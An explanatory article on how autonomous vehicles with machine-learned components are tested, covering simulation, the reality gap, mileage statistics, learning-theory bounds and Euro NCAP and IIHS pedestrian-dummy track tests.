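# Simulation and closed-track testing of autonomous vehicles with machine-learned components

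## How a self-driving car is built and tested

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human driver. The hardware consists of sensors, computers and the motors that work the steering and brakes. The software turns sensor readings into a path, and the path into steering, acceleration and braking. Much of the software today consists of learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Developers test these systems in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads. Road testing alone is not enough, because proving safety that way would take an impractical number of miles, and the most dangerous situations are rare and developers cannot responsibly stage them in live traffic.

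The usual example of such a situation is a child running out from behind a parked car. This happened in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, 2026, according to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026). A driverless car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, struck a child who ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school. Waymo reported minor injuries. The company said the car was traveling at about 17 mph before it braked and under 6 mph at contact, in a statement quoted by Education Week (2026).

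### From the sensors to the brakes

Many of these cars carry cameras, lidar and radar. Cameras record colour and texture. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections to produce a cloud of points, each at a measured distance. Radar uses radio waves, which pass through rain, fog and dust, and it measures speed directly. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues for combining all three, against developers who rely on cameras alone. While the child is behind the SUV, the sensors register little or nothing of her. As she emerges, over a few tenths of a second, the camera picks up a strip of coat and a leg, and the lidar returns a handful of points where there had been empty air. Radar contributes less here because it measures motion towards or away from the car much better than motion across its path.

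Perception software turns these readings into a list of objects, each with a type, a position and a speed. This step almost always uses machine learning, because nobody has managed to write rules that reliably pick out a child from raw pixels. A detection network typically gives each candidate object a confidence score, and the software drops candidates that score too low. A half-hidden child can therefore score too low for several camera frames, and during that time later parts of the system don't receive her as an object. Meanwhile, localization software calculates the car's own position, often using a detailed map.

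The software then predicts where each road user will go over the next several seconds, usually with a learned model that uses past movements and the layout of the road. A child who has been visible for a fifth of a second gives the model little past movement to use. Planning software then chooses the car's path and speed, using a mix of learned models, handwritten rules and formulas that score possible paths. The mix varies by company. Planning also covers what the car does before any child appears. NHTSA opened its investigation of the Santa Monica crash to find out whether the car had been appropriately cautious so close to a school at drop-off time.

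Last, control software converts the planned path into steering, throttle and brake commands. This software often uses no machine learning. For example, a formula may steer the car towards a point further along the path while a feedback loop corrects the speed. After the commands are sent, the brakes still have to build up pressure and the tyres have to grip the road.

Small delays along this chain can determine whether the car stops in time. At 17 mph, a car travels 7.6 metres every second. Suppose the child appears 8 metres ahead, the brakes take 0.3 seconds to engage, and the car then slows by 7 metres per second every second, which is hard braking on a dry road. The car travels 2.3 metres during the delay and another 4.1 metres while braking, so it stops 1.6 metres short of her. If the delay is 0.6 seconds, the car is still moving at about 7 mph when it reaches her.

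### Modular and end-to-end systems

An ADS with separate parts for perception, prediction, planning and control, like the one just described, is a modular system. According to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), its practical advantages are that engineers can debug, improve or replace one part at a time. If the car hits the child, they can check whether the perception part ever reported her. The weakness is in the handovers between parts. Engineers may tune perception for a detection score that has little to do with good planning, and the planner does not receive any information that the object list leaves out, such as that the child is leaning forward to run.

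In an end-to-end system, one learned model maps sensor data to a driving path or to steering and braking. A simple example, cited in *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026), is conditional imitation learning. The model takes a camera image, a few measurements of the car's own state and a command such as "turn left", and outputs a driving action without first producing a list of objects. The term "end-to-end" has broadened, and *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) also applies it to systems that keep recognisable parts for perception and planning but train them together, so that training uses errors in the final path to adjust the perception part too.

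Waymo's present design falls between the two. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one learned component that combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions, and a larger model that uses images and language to interpret unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path. A separate layer of software checks each path before the car follows it. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios for *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. These companies are Waymo's commercial rivals, and the contrast may be smaller than he suggests. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* finds much of Waymo's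 design close to the way Tesla and Wayve describe theirs.

Testers can check the planner of a modular system by giving it a made-up object list ("child, 8 metres ahead, moving left") without any images. An end-to-end system without such an interface needs sensor data, so any simulated test of it depends on the quality of the simulated sensor data.

### Training and data distributions

Training means adjusting a network's internal numbers, often many millions of them, until its outputs match a set of examples. For a pedestrian detector, people draw boxes around the pedestrians in a large collection of images. A program then repeatedly runs the images through the network, measures how far the network's boxes are from the human ones, and shifts every number slightly to reduce the error. A network that produces a driving path can be trained to match the path a human driver took in the same situation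 (imitation learning), or it can drive in a simulator where a scoring rule rewards or penalises the outcome (reinforcement learning). The finished network contains no line of code that defines a child, so engineers have to test it to find out how it responds to, for example, a child in a shiny raincoat.

A data distribution is the range of inputs that a source produces and how often each one occurs. Cameras on cars in sunny Phoenix produce a different distribution from the same cameras in a Helsinki winter. Researchers call this difference domain shift. A network that does well on new images from the same source as its training data may do worse on images from elsewhere. This matters for detecting the child in two ways. Children who dart out from behind cars are scarce in recordings of ordinary driving, so the network has few examples of them. Simulated images also come from a different source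 than real ones, and even when they look convincing to a person, they can differ in noise, edges or fine texture, which may affect the network's output.

### Open loop and closed loop

In an open-loop test, the system processes recorded input, and its outputs don't affect what it senses next. In the common form, described in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025), the system receives real sensor data from a recorded drive and proposes a path for the next few seconds. Testers score this path against the human driver's path or against the known positions of lanes and vehicles. This takes little computation, and all the sensor data are real. But the recording shows only what the human driver's car encountered. If the system brakes too late for a child, the next frame still comes from a car that braked in time. Small errors therefore never add up, and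 the system never has to recover from a position that the human driver would have avoided.

In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change what it senses next. For example, a brake command slows the car, the sensors collect data from the new position, and the system computes its next command from that data. This loop can repeat ten or more times a second.

A car's movements can change what it sees, and other road users can react to it. A test may include only one of these two kinds of feedback. The European Union's rules for approving automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, refer to closed-loop testing in which simulated objects respond to the system's actions. *DriveE2E* (2025) presents a hybrid in which the simulator generates new sensor data for the car while all other road users repeat recorded movements. In such a test, the child keeps running along her recorded path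 even if the car has already stopped across it, and she may run into its side.

Other methods fall between open and closed loop. In NAVSIM v1, a benchmark for driving software, the system plans once and a simple simulation plays that plan out for a few seconds. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classes this as open-loop because the system gets no feedback. Cao and colleagues add a second stage, in which the system plans again from camera views rendered in advance at places where the car might end up. These places are half a metre apart sideways and five metres apart lengthwise. The views closest to where the first plan ended count most towards the score.

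### The test settings, from virtual to real

Tests differ in which of their parts are real. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes six parts: the road and its conditions, the other road users, the sensor data, the localization, the vehicle's motion, and the computer with its driving software. The table shows which of these are typically real, leaving out the road and localization for brevity.

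| Setting | Sensor data | Vehicle motion | Other road users | Computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop replay | Real, recorded | Recorded | Recorded | Usually an office machine |
| Software-in-the-loop | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Usually an office machine |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Real vehicle part |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Simulated | Real | Simulated | Usually the vehicle's own |
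| Mixed reality | Real, with virtual objects inserted | Real | Virtual, sometimes with real ones | Usually the vehicle's own |
| Closed track | Real | Real | Dummies or hired drivers | The vehicle's own |
| Public road | Real | Real | Real | The vehicle's own |

Open-loop replay can include the child only if a car has recorded such an event. Software-in-the-loop testing removes that limit by running the driving software with a simulated vehicle in a wholly simulated world. Testers can vary the child's speed, clothing and starting point and run thousands of versions in parallel.

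Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects a real vehicle part, such as the computer that will go into the car, to the simulation. This can reveal timing problems. A detector that runs fast enough on a powerful office machine may run too slowly on the car's own computer, and a half-second delay can be enough for the car to hit a child.

In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a real car runs on an empty track or a test bed while a simulator supplies its sensor input. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) describes the cycle on a small-scale vehicle. The simulator renders an image, the driving software computes a command from it, and the physical vehicle carries out the command. Tracking cameras then measure the vehicle's position, and the simulator moves the virtual vehicle to match before rendering the next image.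 This method tests real brakes and tyres without endangering pedestrians, who exist only in the simulator.

Mixed reality adds virtual objects to real sensor data. In the same 2025 set-up, the software uses a transparency mask to lay a rendered obstacle over the live camera picture. For the depth sensor, it compares the real and virtual distances at every pixel and keeps the nearer one, so that a virtual object hides whatever is behind it. The street, the light and the sensor noise are real, but the object that the test is about, such as a child, is artificial.

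In a closed-track test, a real vehicle drives on a site closed to public traffic. If the scenario involves a child, a dummy usually takes the child's place. The car's sensors and brakes work as they would on a street, but a dummy on a moving platform differs from a real child, and a track seldom has the clutter of a school street. On public roads everything is real, but testers can't control what happens, and they can drive past schools for months without meeting the situation they want to test.

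In practice, developers combine the settings. Waymo (2020) described using a closed course to check that its simulated car brakes like the real one. It also described driving on public roads with a trained operator on board, then simulating what the car would have done if the operator had not taken over. The labels in the table are also inexact. The EU regulation still counts a test as a track test when the other road users exist only as artificial signals to the car's sensors, though others would call this vehicle-in-the-loop or mixed-reality testing.

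### The reality gap

The reality gap is the difference between what happens in simulation and what happens in the matching real situation. One part of it comes from simulated sensor data that differ from real sensor data, and this part is the perception gap. How developers simulate a camera or a lidar, and how well, is a large subject of its own. Another part comes from vehicle motion: simulated brakes, tyres and steering respond differently from the physical ones, which engineers call the actuation gap. The third source is the behaviour of other road users. A simulated child may cross at a steady run and clear the lane, where a real one catches sight of the car and freezes in front of it. (Some authors use "behaviour gap" for something else, namely the difference in how the ADS itself acts in simulation and in reality.)

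A visible difference between a simulated picture and a real one matters to a tester only if it changes the test's verdict. Lambertenghi and colleagues name two ways the verdict can be wrong. False confidence is a simulated pass where the real vehicle would fail. In the earlier example of the child 8 metres ahead, if the simulator draws her with crisp outlines and the detector picks her up at once, the simulated car stops after 6.4 metres. If the real camera shows a dark coat against a dark SUV and detection takes 0.3 seconds longer, the real car needs 8.7 metres and hits her. A false alarm is a simulated failure that does not occur on the real vehicle. For example, the detector might miss the simulated child because of an odd texture on her rendered coat, and engineers would then spend weeks on a fault in the simulator. False confidence is more dangerous because it can put an unsafe car on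 the road.

A simulator can also give the right result because its errors cancel out. Suppose it makes detection 0.3 seconds too quick but also makes the brakes too weak, so that the simulated car slows by 4.5 metres per second every second while the real car slows by 7. At 17 mph both cars need 8.7 metres to stop, and the simulation seems to match reality. At 30 mph the simulated car needs 24 metres and the real one 21. If the child is 22 metres ahead, the simulator wrongly predicts a collision that the real car would avoid.

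## What statistics and theory say about testing learned software

A developer could avoid the reality gap by driving real cars on real roads and counting the crashes. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how many miles that would take. They used the 2013 death rate on US roads, 1.09 per 100 million miles, as their benchmark.

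### The mileage argument

Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile. If F stays the same and the miles are independent of each other, the chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ. Even a car exactly as deadly as the average human driver will often go a long way without killing anyone. To say with 95% confidence that a car is no worse than that, a tester needs so many death-free miles that the average driver would have only a 5% chance of matching them:

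(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F)

The numerator is −3.00, and for a very small F the denominator is almost exactly −F. So n is about 3/F, which statisticians call the rule of three. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, n is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to drive that far.

That is the minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies, and it supports only the claim that the car is no worse than human drivers. Showing that a car is 20% better takes about 5 billion miles, and even then the test has only a 50% chance of detecting the improvement. Raising that chance to 80% takes 11 billion miles, or 215 billion if the car is only 5% better.

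These billion-mile figures rely on the normal distribution (the bell curve), which *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises as inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This matters little at 5 billion miles, where the calculation assumes about 43 deaths, but a great deal for a much safer car. For a car with a tenth of the human death rate, the same formula requires 31 million miles, but driving that far without a death only rules out rates above about 10 deaths per 100 million miles, nine times the human rate. The rule of three is a better guide for such a car, which has a 74% chance of completing the required 275 million miles without a death.

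Critics have also disputed what to count. Driverless Future argues for counting fatal crashes rather than deaths, since one crash can kill several people, and arrives at 291 million miles. Waymo notes that human statistics often count crashes, while a fleet operator counts its own vehicles that crash. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022, the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A similar correction for fatal crashes would raise the human rate and so reduce the mileage needed, whereas counting fatal crashes instead of deaths increases it.

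Testers can also count events more common than deaths. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, suggested counting crashes of any kind, which he estimated from the RAND graph would require about 1 million miles. Kalra and Paddock's own table gives 1.6 million miles for reported crashes and 3.9 million for reported injuries, again assuming none occur. Bishop reasoned that driverless cars will still have the seat belts and airbags that keep most crashes from becoming fatal. However, these do not protect pedestrians. An ADS might also have very few minor crashes but, on rare occasions, fail to brake at all, in which case its crash count would be a poor guide to its death rate.

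### Today's fleets and software updates

Kalra (2016) noted in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 cars could drive the required 275 million miles in six weeks, and concluded that widespread deployment would be the true test. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It had earlier put its pace at over 4 million miles a week, so its fleet probably passed 275 million in early July.

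This does not complete the RAND test, which requires no deaths, because Waymo publishes fatal and serious-injury crashes as a single category. At least one fatal crash has involved a Waymo car. According to Humanoid Liability, an online incident tracker, a speeding Tesla hit stopped vehicles in San Francisco in January 2025, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. Nobody blames the Waymo, but the human death rate also includes crashes involving stationary cars. With one death, the same method requires 435 million miles instead of 275 million. The human death rate is also a poor benchmark for Waymo because it covers every kind of road and vehicle in the country, while most of Waymo's miles are on city streets without snow. Waymo advises against comparing its record with a national average.

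The fleet has ample data on less extreme outcomes. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than its benchmark for local human drivers, which works out to about 3 crashes instead of the 58 expected at the benchmark rate.

Software updates raise a harder problem because they can change F, which the derivation assumed stays the same. Waymo's 271 million miles come from many software releases, each of which it approved separately. Suppose a release stays in service for four weeks and the fleet drives 16 million miles on it. If nobody dies, the rule of three excludes only death rates above 19 per 100 million miles, or 17 times the human rate. At that pace, reaching 275 million miles on one release would take over a year. As Lambertenghi and colleagues point out, software changes can require new evidence, and the driving that supplies it exposes other road users to the failures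 it is meant to find.

How much of the old driving record still applies after an update depends on what changed. Waymo treats the record as a check on its approval process, and argues that a process with good results so far will probably give similar results in new areas. That argument could be extended to new releases, though it is much weaker for a new perception network than for a corrected map, where it is reasonable. Counting injury crashes also gives some protection. Over 16 million miles, Waymo's present rate implies about 11 injury crashes and the human benchmark about 60, so a return to average human driving would show up within days. But a new fault that affects only children stepping out from behind SUVs might add one crash to the 11, which is too small an increase to notice.

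### Why more simulation does not fix a wrong simulator

A simulator can produce 275 million miles for every software release without injuring anyone. The usefulness of those miles depends on how accurately the simulator reproduces real driving, and running more miles does not improve that accuracy.

Suppose a tester wants to know how often a car hits a child in a certain kind of dart-out. The true rate is p, the rate in the simulator is q, and the tester's estimate is the share of N simulated runs that end in a collision. The estimate misses p by the sum of two things: the luck of the particular runs (estimate minus q) and the fault of the simulator (q minus p). When we square that sum and average over many repetitions of the experiment, the cross term disappears, because the luck averages out to zero. What remains is:

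mean squared error = q(1 − q)/N + (q − p)²

The first term is the variance, which shrinks as N grows, and the second is the squared bias, which does not contain N.

Suppose the true collision rate is 1 in 1,000 runs and the simulated rate is 1 in 10,000, perhaps because the simulator draws every child with a crisp outline. The table gives the typical size of each error in collisions per 10,000 runs, for which the correct answer is 10.

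| Simulated runs | Typical random error | Bias | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 100 million | 0.01 | 9.0 | 9.0 |

After 10,000 simulated runs, more runs barely reduce the error. About 1,230 tests with the real car would give an error as small as any number of simulated tests could.

The larger simulation is also more misleading. If the true collision rate is 1 in 1,000 runs, a tester who sees no collisions in 2,000 simulated runs can correctly claim, by the rule of three, that the rate is below 1.5 in 1,000. A tester who sees 100 collisions in a million simulated runs will report a rate of 1 in 10,000, give or take 20%, which is a tenth of the true rate. Importance sampling, which concentrates the runs on situations likely to cause failures, produces the same wrong estimate with fewer runs.

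### How often a simulated pass hides a real failure

A failure rate is an average over many scenarios. Engineers also use simulation to judge single ones, and for that they need to know how often the simulated and real verdicts agree. Suppose that a team runs 1,000 dart-out scenarios both in simulation and on a real car, with these results (the numbers are invented):

| | Real pass | Real failure | Total |
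|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated pass | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Simulated failure | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The simulated and real failure rates are both 10%, so the bias of the last example is zero, but the verdicts still differ in 80 scenarios. The simulation missed 40 of the 100 real failures, which means that 4.4% of its 900 passes were wrong. The verdicts agree in 92% of scenarios, but a program that always answered "pass" would be right in 90%.

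The 4.4% depends on this set of scenarios as much as on the simulator. If the simulator still caught 60% of real failures and had the same false-alarm rate, but the scenarios were so hard that the real car failed half of them, about 30% of simulated passes would hide a real failure. In easy scenarios, where the real car fails once in 1,000, only about 1 in 2,400 would. Simulated passes are therefore least reliable in the difficult scenarios that developers search for.

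Filling in such a table requires driving the real car, and the rule of three applies again. To claim with 95% confidence that the real car would fail fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the tests it passes in simulation, a team would have to repeat about 3,000 simulated passes physically and see no failures. Most published experiments that measure disagreement are far smaller.

Paired tests can also correct a biased failure rate from simulation. The tester takes the rate from a very large simulation and adds the average difference between real and simulated outcomes in the pairs. The reduction in real tests depends on how often the real and simulated verdicts disagree. With the 8% disagreement in the table, this method needs only about 11% fewer real tests than testing the car without the simulator. If the verdicts disagreed in 2% of scenarios, it would need 78% fewer.

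### Why learned components weaken ordinary test reasoning

Nothing so far depends on machine learning. Passing one test always gives engineers some evidence about untested cases, but they need a reason to think the result carries over, and with conventional software they usually have several.

Conventional testing relies on a written specification. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) starts from the car industry's V process, which ties each kind of test to a requirement or design document. An engineer who tests an airbag controller can look up how hard an impact must be before the bag inflates. There is no such document for "child". It would have to cover a toddler on a scooter, a ten-year-old bent over a dropped ball and a pair of legs below a car door. For a learned detector, the training examples take its place, and *Toward a Framework for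 Highly Automated Vehicle Safety Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2018) classes training sets as implicit requirements. If the set contains no children in wheelchairs, a reviewer has no written requirement that would reveal the gap.

They also want vehicles to pass tests for the right reason. A car may stop short of a simulated child without ever detecting her, because it slowed for a double-parked SUV. They suggest building observability points into the system, where testers can read what it has computed. The object list can serve as one in a modular system, but an end-to-end system may have no equivalent.

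Another reason is that conventional software often behaves predictably between two tested cases. If a car with a simple braking formula stops in time from 20 mph and from 30 mph, it will stop from 25. But a learned detector that finds a child at 8 metres and at 10 may miss her at 9. Suppose it gives her a confidence score of 0.62 at 8 metres and 0.60 at 10, and the software drops anything below 0.50. If the score could never change by more than 0.1 per metre, these two tests would cover every distance in between. If it can change by 0.3 per metre, the tests would have to be no more than about 0.7 metres apart. For large networks, the provable limits on how fast the score can change are usually too loose to be useful. Testing must also cover variables other than distance. Ten variables with ten values each, such as her height, her speed and the angle of the sun, make 10 billion combinations,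 and there are many more variables, such as the print on her coat. Handwritten code can also change its behaviour abruptly, but a programmer can find the condition that causes the change and test on both sides of it.

Updates are also a more serious problem for a perception network than for a braking formula, because their effects are harder to contain. When a programmer changes one function, other engineers can trace which parts of the program use it and retest those. Retraining, however, changes weights throughout the network. A team that adds pictures of shiny raincoats to fix one weakness may make the network worse at recognizing umbrellas, and can only find out by testing.

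Finally, a system that learned to drive in a simulator may have overfitted to that simulator. If simulated pedestrians always stop when a car comes within three metres, reinforcement learning can produce a car that pushes through crowds, because training never penalized it for doing so. The car then passes tests in the same simulator because the pedestrians there behave the same way.

In 2016, Koopman and Wagner saw ways to validate such cars. They proposed having a simpler component, which engineers can check by established methods, supervise the complicated one and overrule it when necessary. The supervisor needs its own evidence, such as a direct check for lidar returns in the car's path. If it relies on the same object list as the planner and a child is missing from that list, it will approve a path that hits her. Koopman and Wagner also proposed fault injection, in which testers deliberately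 corrupt a signal or switch off a part to see how the rest of the system responds.

### A bound from learning theory

Theorists have asked directly how a classifier's error in one setting limits its error in another. The best-known answer comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They had tasks such as spam filtering in mind, but their result also covers a detector that answers "child" or "no child", with simulated images as one setting and real images as the other. With probability at least 1 − δ:

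real error ≤ simulated error + ½D + 4√[(2d ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m] + λ

The simulated error is the share of simulated images that the detector gets wrong.

D measures how much the simulated and real images differ for classifiers of a given general type. Two such classifiers may disagree with each other at different rates on the simulated images and the real ones. D is twice the largest difference between those rates over all possible pairs of classifiers. Measuring it doesn't require labeled images.

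The square root term accounts for having only m images of each kind. In it, d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the type of classifier is. It is the largest number of images that such classifiers can label in every possible way.

The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error in simulation and error in the real world that any single classifier of this type can achieve. It is large if similar scenes are labeled differently in the two settings. For example, the simulator may label a child as present when only her shoe is visible, while people labeling real photographs leave her out.

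The proof compares our detector with the classifier that achieves λ, called the ideal classifier. On real images, our detector's error is at most its rate of disagreement with the ideal classifier plus the ideal classifier's own error. Moving from real to simulated images changes the rate of disagreement by at most ½D. On simulated images, that rate is at most the sum of the two classifiers' errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound, except for the term that allows for a limited sample.

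The bound is useless as a safety figure at realistic values. With a million images of each kind and a VC dimension of a million, which is modest for a modern network, the square-root term alone is about 21, while an error rate cannot exceed 1. Even with a VC dimension of 1,000, the term is 0.68. If the networks are flexible enough to tell simulated images from real ones every time, which is often easy, ½D reaches its maximum of 1 and the bound again allows any error rate. Measuring λ requires labelled real images, which could instead be used to measure the detector's real error directly. Ben-David and colleagues say that their bounds are relative to the best joint classifier, not absolute.

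If all these terms were somehow small, with a simulated error of 1%, ½D of 20%, λ of 2% and a negligible square root, the real error would be at most 23%, and it might well be 1%. Even an exact figure would be an average over separate images, whereas a collision depends on whether the detector misses the same child for half a second straight. The bound is useful mainly for showing what a developer has to assume for a low simulated error to carry over, namely that the simulated and real images are alike in the ways that matter to the network and that the labels mean the same thing in both settings.

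### Handwritten software and tests on object lists

The gap between simulated and real sensor data predates machine learning, and removing the neural networks would not remove it. If a handwritten program treats any cluster of at least 20 lidar points as an obstacle, and a simulated coat returns 30 points while a real black coat returns 12, the program passes in simulation and fails on the road. But engineers can read the number 20 in the code, so they know to compare the number of points in simulation and on the street, which they can measure in an afternoon with a coat and a lidar. With a learned detector, they don't know in advance which differences matter.

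Testers can also avoid the perception gap when testing a planner, learned or handwritten, by giving it object lists instead of images. This is a good way to find planning faults, such as driving too fast past a row of parked cars outside a school. However, a planner trained in simulation may still be overfitted to the simulated pedestrians, and the results hold only if the object list is right. The chance of a collision is at most the chance of a seriously wrong list plus the chance that the planner fails with a good one. If the planner fails in 1 encounter in 100,000 and perception fails in 1 in 1,000, this upper bound is about 1 in 1,000, and making the planner ten times more reliable hardly changes it. Testers can use a perception error model to add typical mistakes to the lists, but they need real sensor data to find out which mistakes are typical.

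## Closed-track tests with child dummies, bicycles and obstacles

A closed-track test uses real sensors, computer and brakes, so errors in simulating them cannot distort the result. A machine pulls a child dummy out from behind a row of parked vehicles as the car approaches. A crew has to reset the scene after every run, so a track programme might contain only a few hundred runs.

Much of the public detail about these tests is about driver assistance rather than automated driving. Euro NCAP, an organisation that rates new cars for European buyers, tests automatic emergency braking (AEB), which applies the brakes when a collision is close but leaves the human driver responsible for everything else. Euro NCAP (2025) called its 2026 rules the largest revision since it introduced overall ratings in 2009. The tests with child and cyclist dummies are in the *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol*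 (2026). ADS developers can use the same equipment and methods but do not have to follow the protocol.

### How a run works

The laboratory uses a dry, level, evenly paved track. The area near the car's path must have no manhole covers or reflective studs, which can cause odd sensor readings, and nothing in the background may be shaped like the dummy. The air temperature must be between 5 and 40 °C, with no rain and little wind. Daytime tests need at least 2,000 lux of even light, and the car must not drive straight into the sun.

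The dummy has moving limbs and is soft so that a collision does not wreck the car. It stands on a low platform that either runs along a belt or drives itself. A steering robot keeps the car within 5 centimetres of its planned line. The car's speed may exceed the chosen value by at most 1 km/h, and the dummy's speed must be within 0.2 km/h of its chosen value. Instruments record the positions of the car and the dummy at least 100 times a second, to within 3 centimetres.

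The laboratory times the dummy so that, if the car does not react, a chosen point on the car's front will hit it. Euro NCAP expresses this point as a percentage of the car's width, where 50% is the middle of the bonnet. The run is invalid if the car or the dummy strays outside the tolerances before the car reacts. A valid run ends when the car stops, touches the dummy or no longer has it in its path. The main result is the speed at impact, which is zero if the car avoided the dummy.

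This procedure needs some adjustment for an ADS. The robots hold an AEB car at a fixed speed until its emergency system takes over, whereas an ADS sets its own speed and may slow down as soon as it detects a row of parked cars. If the car slows down and the dummy starts on a fixed schedule, the dummy will cross well ahead of the car, and the run will no longer test emergency braking. The testers can instead release the dummy according to the car's actual position, but they also want to measure how cautiously the car drives.

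### Euro NCAP's child and cyclist tests

Euro NCAP's child dummy is about 1.15 metres tall, the height of a typical six-year-old. It comes out on the near side of the road from behind two dark parked cars, a small family car next to its path and a small SUV behind that. The test car approaches at 10 to 60 km/h, in steps of 10, and the laboratory aims for an impact at 25%, 50% or 75% of the car's width. This makes 18 combinations by day and the same 18 at night, when the car uses low beams under prescribed lighting.

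The child dummy moves at 5 km/h. Euro NCAP calls this a running child, but its walking adult moves at the same speed and its running adult at 8 km/h. This difference in speed can decide whether the car hits the dummy. For example, if the parked cars stand 1 metre to the side of a 1.8-metre-wide test car and the laboratory aims for the middle of the bonnet, the dummy has to cover 1.9 metres in the open, which takes 1.4 seconds at 5 km/h. A car travelling at 60 km/h is then 23 metres away when the dummy appears. If the car brakes at 9 m/s², it needs 15.4 metres to stop, which leaves just under half a second to detect the dummy and build up brake pressure. At 8 km/h, the dummy appears when the car is only 14 metres away, so the car cannot stop in time even if it brakes immediately. With the same delay as before, it hits the dummy at about 45 km/h.

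Euro NCAP's cyclist dummy represents an adult on a bicycle, and there is no child version. The dummy crosses from the near side at 15 km/h, or at 10 km/h from behind parked cars, and from the far side at 20 km/h. In other tests it rides ahead of the car in the same direction, or crosses the path of a turning car.

The manufacturer first submits a predicted result for every combination, based on simulation or just its own claim. The laboratory then tests only a random sample, leaving out combinations for which the manufacturer predicted the worst grade. For the child dummy, it picks three standard combinations and two harder ones by day, and the same numbers at night, so ten basic runs verify the whole set. If a car does worse than predicted, the manufacturer can pay for two more runs, and the car has to pass both.

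A car can pass even if it hits the dummy. In a standard combination, a car that starts at 60 km/h earns full marks if it stops in time, three quarters if it hits the dummy at up to 10 km/h, half at up to 20 and a quarter at up to 30. The laboratory also allows a 2 km/h difference between predicted and measured impact speeds, so a very light touch can still count as no collision. Partial credit makes sense for a consumer rating because a slower impact usually does less harm, but an ADS developer would probably want to know about every contact with a child dummy.

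The 2026 rules also include variations that Euro NCAP calls robustness layers, and the laboratory draws one at random for each scenario. For example, the child dummy may move 3 km/h faster or 2 km/h slower, or cross at an angle of 20 degrees. Euro NCAP relies on data that the manufacturer has collected on the road for variations in appearance, weather and sun glare, which the laboratory doesn't reproduce on the track. Variation in the child's appearance is one of ten layers that share a quarter of a point in the child tests, so it is worth 0.025 of the 60 points available for frontal collisions.

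### Reflective clothing and emergency braking

Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested how much a pedestrian's clothing affects automatic braking at night. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that also rates cars. They used three 2023-model small SUVs: a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. Each had one or more forward cameras, and two also had radar. The systems tested were driver-assistance systems, and none of the cars could drive itself.

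In Kidd and Spivey's tests, each car approached a crosswalk at night at 40 km/h while an adult mannequin crossed from the near or the far side. The mannequin wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective running jacket over black clothes, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. They tested each outfit with no street lighting, with 10 lux and with 20 lux, the level that US highway authorities recommend for crosswalks. They also tested the black clothes with high beams. They ran each of the 26 conditions up to three times, stopping early if a car clearly did or did not respond.

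The cars hit the mannequin in 59% of the 167 runs. The CR-V hit it in 84% of its 55 runs, the CX-5 in 88% of 59, and the Forester in 2% of 53 (one collision). The table shows how much each car, using low beams, slowed before reaching the mannequin.

| Clothing | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Only with street lighting | 30% with no lighting, 31% at 10 lux, 84% at 20 lux | Stopped every time |
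| White | Only with street lighting, by more than 40% | 34% on average | Stopped every time |
| Reflective jacket | Did not slow | 53% with no lighting, 58% at 10 lux, 62% at 20 lux | Stopped every time |
| Reflective strips | Did not slow | Did not slow | Stopped in all runs but one |

Most surprisingly, the CX-5 slowed for a mannequin in plain black clothes but did not slow when the same clothes had reflective strips on the joints. Such strips help human drivers recognise a walking person, and road workers and emergency crews wear something similar. Kidd and Spivey do not know why the car failed to slow, but they suggest that the strips may have broken up the figure, so that the software detected separate pieces instead of a human shape. They also note that real safety clothing has its strips on bright fabric, which might work better.

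The 59% depends on the mix of outfits and lighting that the researchers chose, so it is not an estimate of how often such cars hit people at night. They did not test the differences for statistical significance because they had so few cars. But two of the three cars never responded to the strips at any level of street lighting, which is hard to attribute to chance.

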